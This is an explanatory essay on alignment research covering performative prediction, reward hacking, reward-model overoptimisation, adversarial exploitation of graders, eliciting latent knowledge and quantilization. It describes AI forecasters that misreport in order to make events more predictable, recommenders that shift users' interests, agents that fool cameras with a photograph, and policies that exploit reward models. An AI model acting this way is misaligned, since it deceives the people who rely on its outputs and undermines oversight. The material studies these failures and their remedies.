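With λ = 0.5, a first look into the unexplored side passage still earns 1 bit, a dark room earns 0, and tossing a fair coin earns −0.5. The robot therefore explores first and avoids noise afterwards. In practice, the method estimates information gain from visit counts. Furutanpey and Dustdar tested it on small versions of the butterfly field and the maze, and left a detailed comparison with other methods to later work. Once the robot has nothing left to learn, the dark room is still one of the best places to be under their formula.

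### Forecasts that change the outcome

An agent that can't move to an easier environment may still be able to make its current one easier to predict. A forecast can change what people do, and so change the event it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of credit scoring, where customers may change their finances to suit the model that predicts whether they will repay.

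Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p for an event, and the true probability then becomes

q = 0.2 + 0.6p.

The forecaster loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so its expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

As with the curiosity reward, this splits into unpredictability, q(1 − q), and error, (p − q)², which here comes from misreporting.

| Announced p | True q | Unpredictability | Misreporting | Expected loss |
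|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Only 0.5 is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after the forecaster announces it, but it also has the highest loss of any forecast. Announcing 0 instead makes the event more predictable, which lowers the loss by 0.09, while the forecast's error adds only 0.04. The forecaster therefore gains by changing the event's probability and misreporting it. It can't get the full 0.09 reduction by reporting accurately. The true probability is 0.2 after it announces 0, but announcing 0.2 would raise that probability to 0.32.

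The forecaster has to predict its own influence correctly to know that 0 and 1 are the best announcements, so a better model would not help.

A weaker influence can also distort the forecast. If q = 0.1 + 0.2p, the self-consistent forecast is 0.125, with an expected loss of about 0.109. The agent can lower its expected loss to 0.1 by announcing 0, even though the true probability is then 0.1.

### What scoring rules can fix

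Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting its true belief. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no strictly proper rule ensures, for every kind of influence, that the best-scoring forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the probabilities that result from making it. Under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never is. They also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes under 948 randomly generated influences, and the average distance between the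 best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

For events with two outcomes, a designer can make the error arbitrarily small by using a rule whose penalties grow exponentially with p. In the worked example, such a rule can lead the forecaster to announce 0.525 when the true probability is 0.515, but it must penalize a small misreport about 22,000 times as heavily near two-thirds as near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate has similarly uneven penalties, and that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs simpler rules that remove the incentive to manipulate in a two-outcome model with audits.

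Honesty may not be enough to prevent a bad outcome when several forecasts are self-consistent. In one example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, because announcing any of them makes it the true probability. Under the example's formula for how readers respond, expected squared error is lowest if the AI announces that a run is certain, which raises the true probability to about 95%. Among the honest forecasts, 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, so the AI has no incentive under this scoring rule to choose the one that makes a run unlikely.

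Self-consistent forecasts can also be useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts can match the resulting probabilities exactly and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. If each borrower's chance of repaying becomes whatever the lender announces, announcing 50% for everyone is perfectly accurate but doesn't help the lender tell borrowers apart.

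Another remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. A doctor might ask for the chance of recovery under each of two treatments, then choose the better one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that this removes the forecast's influence on each conditional outcome, but not its influence on the choice. Suppose treatment A works 60% of the time and treatment B works 10% of the time. An honest forecaster leads the doctor to choose A and has an expected loss of 0.24. If the forecaster falsely gives A a 5% chance, its expected loss falls to 0.09, because the doctor chooses B and never tests the forecast for A.

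*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making two forecasters compete for a fixed total reward. If each forecaster's reward is its own score minus its rival's, steering a doctor toward a more predictable treatment raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster earns more reward by doing it.

### When training finds the incentive

Whether a trained model learns to influence events depends partly on the training method. Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains the forecaster in the worked example on the outcomes of its previous announcement. Each round fits the forecast to those outcomes as if they were fixed. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0.2, 0.32, 0.392 and so on, approaching the honest 0.5 even though 0 has a lower expected loss. In the bank example, the same procedure ends at 10% if the starting forecast is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above. Both results are honest, but the bank's chance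 of survival depends on the starting forecast.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes that a learning system causes in its own future data. Such changes can be good, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. The paper calls an incentive to cause these changes revealed if the system would learn to act on it with unlimited training, and hidden otherwise.

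One of the tests asks a model to predict two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first one perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary gradient training compares each prediction only with the current numbers, and models trained this way learned to predict values near zero, as intended. Population-based training trains many models in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. When it was added with large populations, the models often learned to predict more than 0.5 for the second number, because models that had made their next prediction easier scored better when the procedure compared them.

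In another test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. The table gives its reward.

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. The discount factor was 0, so an agent that ignores its effect on the future should defect. Agents trained with a standard policy-learning method did defect, but adding population-based training often led them to cooperate.

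Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also failed in three of five runs, in which agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. An agent usually earns −0.5 for defecting during periods when it mostly defects and 0 for cooperating during periods when it mostly cooperates, so averaging over both periods can make cooperation look as good as defection. A discount factor of 0 therefore does not guarantee that an agent will ignore its influence on the future.

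Krueger and colleagues reduced these failures in the two tests by moving the models between copies of the environment, so that a different model received the benefit of each change. This did not work in a simulated news service, where a recommender scored higher by predicting clicks more accurately. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made users' interests change faster and further. The simulation was built to allow such changes, so it shows how a training method can amplify them but does not measure how large they are in real news services.

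*Joint Scoring Rules* describes other ways a forecaster could come to exploit its influence. A model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. It might also learn to maximize its score on historical data, where its forecasts can't affect the outcomes, and keep doing so after deployment, when they can. Testing it on more historical data would not reveal the problem.

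## Should an agent optimise a learned evaluation of its plans?

In most of the failures described so far, a learned function produced a score and an agent searched for ways to raise it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, argue that this arrangement can't stay safe once the agent is capable enough. Alex Turner argued this in two essays in 2022, beginning with *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. He describes an agent made up of an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which evaluates them.

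### The actor and the grader

Suppose a designer wants diamonds. The grader estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and the actor looks for the plan with the highest estimate. Turner's argument has four premises:

1. The agent aims for the plan with the highest grade.
2. The grader rates some plans far above their real worth.
3. A capable search finds those plans.
4. No learned grader is free of them.

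If all four conditions hold, a capable agent will carry out a plan that its grader rates far too highly. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, here with a space of plans so large that it includes some with extreme evaluation errors.

Turner illustrates the agent's aim with the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. One version of the son wants to work hard, and another wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike at first, but as the second son gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym. Eventually he looks for an argument so persuasive that she gives him the highest possible rating, whatever he does at school.

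Only an agent that wants high grades for their own sake fits this description. A designer can use grades as training feedback and still get an agent that wants diamonds rather than high grades. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun doesn't fit it either, because he wants the fun and not the rating.

### Prediction errors and scoring errors

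Most graders of plans do two jobs. A forward model predicts the outcome, and a scorer judges how good that outcome is. Let P(o|p) be the true probability that plan p leads to outcome o, and U(o) the outcome's true worth. Hats mark the learned versions. The grade minus the plan's true value is then

Σ [P̂(o|p) − P(o|p)] Û(o) + Σ P(o|p) [Û(o) − U(o)],

where both sums run over outcomes. The first sum is the error from prediction, and the second is the error from scoring.

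| Plan | Grade | True value | Error from prediction | Error from scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig at a site that the model wrongly expects to hold 10 diamonds | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Make 10 pieces of cut glass that the scorer counts as diamonds | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The scorer would give the real result a 0 if the agent chose the empty site, which is model exploitation, but still a 10 if it chose the glass, which is reward hacking.

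An agent that wants its real results to score well has a reason to check its forward model's predictions, for example by inspecting the site before it digs. It has no reason to doubt the scorer, because if the scorer rates the glass highly, the glass counts as a success by the agent's own standard. Only an agent that wants a high grade for the plan itself gains from errors in both the model and the scorer. How much we should expect a reflective agent to exploit its model therefore depends on what it wants. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller could not reflect, but training still selected weights that scored well because of the model's errors.

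### Learned values instead of a grader

Turner's alternative is an agent with learned values, like the son who wants to work hard. Such an agent doesn't want to fool itself, and it would avoid thinking in ways it expects to be misleading.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objects that this only hides the conflict. The agent pursues diamonds as it understands them, and if its concept differs from the designer's, it may find what it considers a brilliant new way to make diamonds but the designer considers an exploit. With learned values, the mismatch is between the designer and the agent instead of between the designer and the grader. Byrnes also thinks Turner's case is strongest against simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of plans.

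Turner's side replies that the two designs fail under different conditions. If training goes exactly as intended, the agent with learned values wants diamonds, while the agent that optimises a grader's evaluations still wants to fool the grader. But this compares perfect values with an imperfect grader, and a perfect grader would leave the agent nothing to exploit.

Turner also argues that an agent's values can be somewhat wrong without disaster, since an agent that loses one of its many diamond-related habits would still mostly make diamonds. Critics answer that gaining a wrong value could be worse than losing a habit. A trainer who once mistook a picture for a diamond and rewarded it may have taught the agent to value pictures of diamonds, and a capable agent could pursue those just as hard. Both sides rely on thought experiments, so how much a small error in learned values matters is still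 an open empirical question.

### Whether planners can avoid the search

Other critics doubt that a useful agent can do without the search. One commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* argues that if planning works well, people will build planners, so researchers have to find ways to make planning safe. Another warns that an agent that doesn't search for the highest-scoring plan may be outcompeted by one that does.

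Turner answers that he objects to searching every possible plan, not to planning itself. He considers such a search wasteful because the agent must then defend its judgment against whatever the search turns up. He says he usually considers at most three plans. Under the optimizer's curse, the best-looking of three equally good plans is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, compared with 4.86 for the best-looking of a million.

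The reply is weaker if the three plans come from habits that training selected over millions of attempts, because training has already done much of the search. People also consider few plans, yet some still talk themselves into destructive ideologies. Turner attributes most such cases to other people who spread ideas to win followers, but a commenter argues that many cases began with someone sincerely trying to answer a hard question.

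Another suggestion is to choose plans at random, giving higher-graded plans a higher probability, because always taking the top grade means selecting noise. Suppose the probability of each plan is proportional to e raised to its grade, and a million ordinary plans have a grade of 0. The agent would pick a single overrated plan about 2% of the time if its grade were 10, and 99.8% of the time if its grade were 20. This randomness therefore protects against modest errors but not against the extreme errors that the argument is about.

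### How flawed a grader has to be

As with forward models, an error that raises every plan's grade equally does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) concludes that the effect of a score's errors depends on how they relate to the behavior that optimization favors.

There is strong evidence that learned systems have exploitable errors. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organization FAR.AI wrote that it knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Its researchers had trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. The adversary beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. Attacks still worked when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions before a move, so giving a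 grader more computing time may not be enough to prevent exploitation.

However, an attacker that can play against a program repeatedly has an advantage that a planner may lack. FAR.AI distinguishes systems by how much they know about the grader and whether they gain from fooling it. It rates the risk as high when the grader's output is the training signal, and lower when the grader only checks the finished system. A grader could also refuse to judge strange plans. Turner replies that the agent can then look for a plan that gets past the refusal, but refusals still leave the agent fewer plans to choose from.

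### Graders that keep learning

The most practical reply is that if people keep correcting the grader on the policy's latest outputs, it only needs to be accurate about what the policy might do next, not about every plan.

Researchers have tested this on language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model, called the policy, is trained to raise its score under the reward model. The answer is the outcome, so no forward model is involved, and any failure comes from scoring. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its preferences. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and under the old one, averaged over the new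 policy's answers. As this distance grew, the policy's score from the large model first rose and then fell, while its score from the smaller model it was optimised against kept rising.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the preference data can support. If the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain over the starting policy is at most

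σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.77σ and 300,000 allow at most 5.16σ. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by about 37%. In experiments over that range, the best true score grew roughly as the square root of ln M, although growth in proportion to ln M fitted some of the results about as well.

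This law assumes that the designer chooses the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't show how much retraining can achieve. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and trained the policy on it. After one round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough. After four rounds, it stayed positive at similar distances. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

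Two results suggest that a grader needs to be accurate beyond the region near the current policy. Reward models trained on comparisons from all rounds did better than those trained only on comparisons from the latest round, though they also had more data. The most reliable method restarted the policy from its original version in every round. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

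Correcting the reward model more often also helps. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model after every few policy updates, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's answers. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. *CoRe* (2026) applies the same idea to video generators, continually refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples.

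Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest recent test in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps, either to counsel patients or to write stories, and measured quality with separate benchmarks. In one version, a second language model looked at a sample of outputs every five steps and wrote penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage.

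| Training signal | Counseling, best | Counseling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Optimising the reward model's score alone kept raising that score while quality fell. Eventually, about 60% of the counseling replies started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Evolving penalties prevented most of the decline.

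Baldo and colleagues also used the habits they had found to build 15,000 new comparisons, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model once. The policy exploited the new model too, mostly through different habits. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on test data, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed which habits each one encouraged.

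These results support continued correction over a single repair, at least for language models of this size and training runs of this length. But the corrections have to keep up with changes in the policy, and someone has to recognize the bad behavior. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the simulated judge was right by definition, so no policy could fool it.

### When the predictions are right

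An agent with a perfect forward model can still choose bad plans if its plans are scored on the wrong thing. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. They argued that an agent seeking reward would use the box to show itself a high reward signal, and that agents seeking accurate predictions or a goal defined by observations would use it too. A knowledge-seeking agent would not, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

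*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, gives a more practical version. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its forward model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan, and people score the predicted video. Suppose the system has two plans and predicts the video for each perfectly.

| Plan | Chance that the diamond stays | Chance that the camera shows a diamond |
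|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | 95% | 95% |
| Leave the door open and put a photograph in front of the camera | 50% | 100% |

The photograph gets the higher score. The agent is not exploiting the forward model here, and a less accurate model might never have predicted that the photograph would work. Retraining the scorer doesn't help if the people giving the new judgments see only the video.

One remedy is to score what the forward model represents about the diamond instead of what the camera will show, but this requires interpreting the model's internal state, which is a long list of unlabeled numbers. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second network, the reporter, to read those numbers and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" One possible reporter translates what the model represents. Another predicts what a person watching the video would say. The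 two give the same answers whenever the video is accurate, so training on those videos can't favor the translator. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 training videos show undetected tampering and carry the wrong label. The translator matches 995 labels and the reporter that imitates people matches all 1,000, so training favors the wrong reporter.

In a related proposal, the agent judges every change, including changes to its own reward, by its current goal. An agent that currently wants the diamond to be safe would then reject a device that merely makes it feel successful. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) traces this idea to work by Yudkowsky and Hibbard in 2011 and 2012 and builds it into a learning algorithm that forecasts the effects of learning from an experience before accepting the update. In the paper's tests, the algorithm reached the best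 possible return where methods that keep a policy close to trusted behavior often could not. The approach depends on the current goal being sound, since the photograph would still satisfy an agent whose goal is already "the camera shows a diamond".

### Limiting the search

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise the worry about scoring in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, and it knows exactly how its environment works, so it has no model errors to exploit. They compare two extremes. A robot with random control settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward computed from camera images might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these extremes.

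Under these conditions, a capable enough agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer provides an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The result applies to a fixed objective, so repeatedly correcting the objective might still keep the agent safe, provided the agent can't do irreversible harm between corrections.

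Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search directly. The designer starts with a source of ordinary plans, such as those a person might make, and ranks them by grade. The agent then picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best.

For example, suppose the source contains a million equally likely plans. Ten of them get the highest grades but do 1,000 units of harm each. The other plans are graded accurately, and their values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

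| Share of plans the agent picks from | Chance of a harmful plan | Expected gain from good plans | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0.001% | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Top 10% | 0.01% | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| Top 1% | 0.1% | 2.66 | 1 | 1.66 |
| Top 0.1% | 1% | 3.34 | 10 | −6.66 |
| Only the highest grade | 100% | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the source, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the source's expected harm. This bound holds however inaccurate the grader is, and the agent doesn't need to know which plans are harmful. Pessimism about uncertain plans works only if the agent can estimate its uncertainty.

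The guarantee also limits the benefit. If one of the million plans is brilliant, an agent that picks from the top 1% will choose it only once in 10,000 attempts. The source must already be fairly safe, and a learned imitation of human plans may not be. Quantilizing each step separately weakens the protection quickly, because at 1% per step a ten-step sequence can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was in the source. The agent therefore has to choose whole plans at once.

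The designer must also set q without knowing how many harmful plans the source contains. In the example, going from the top 1% of plans to the top 0.1% turns a gain into a loss but raises the average grade, because the harmful plans have the highest grades.
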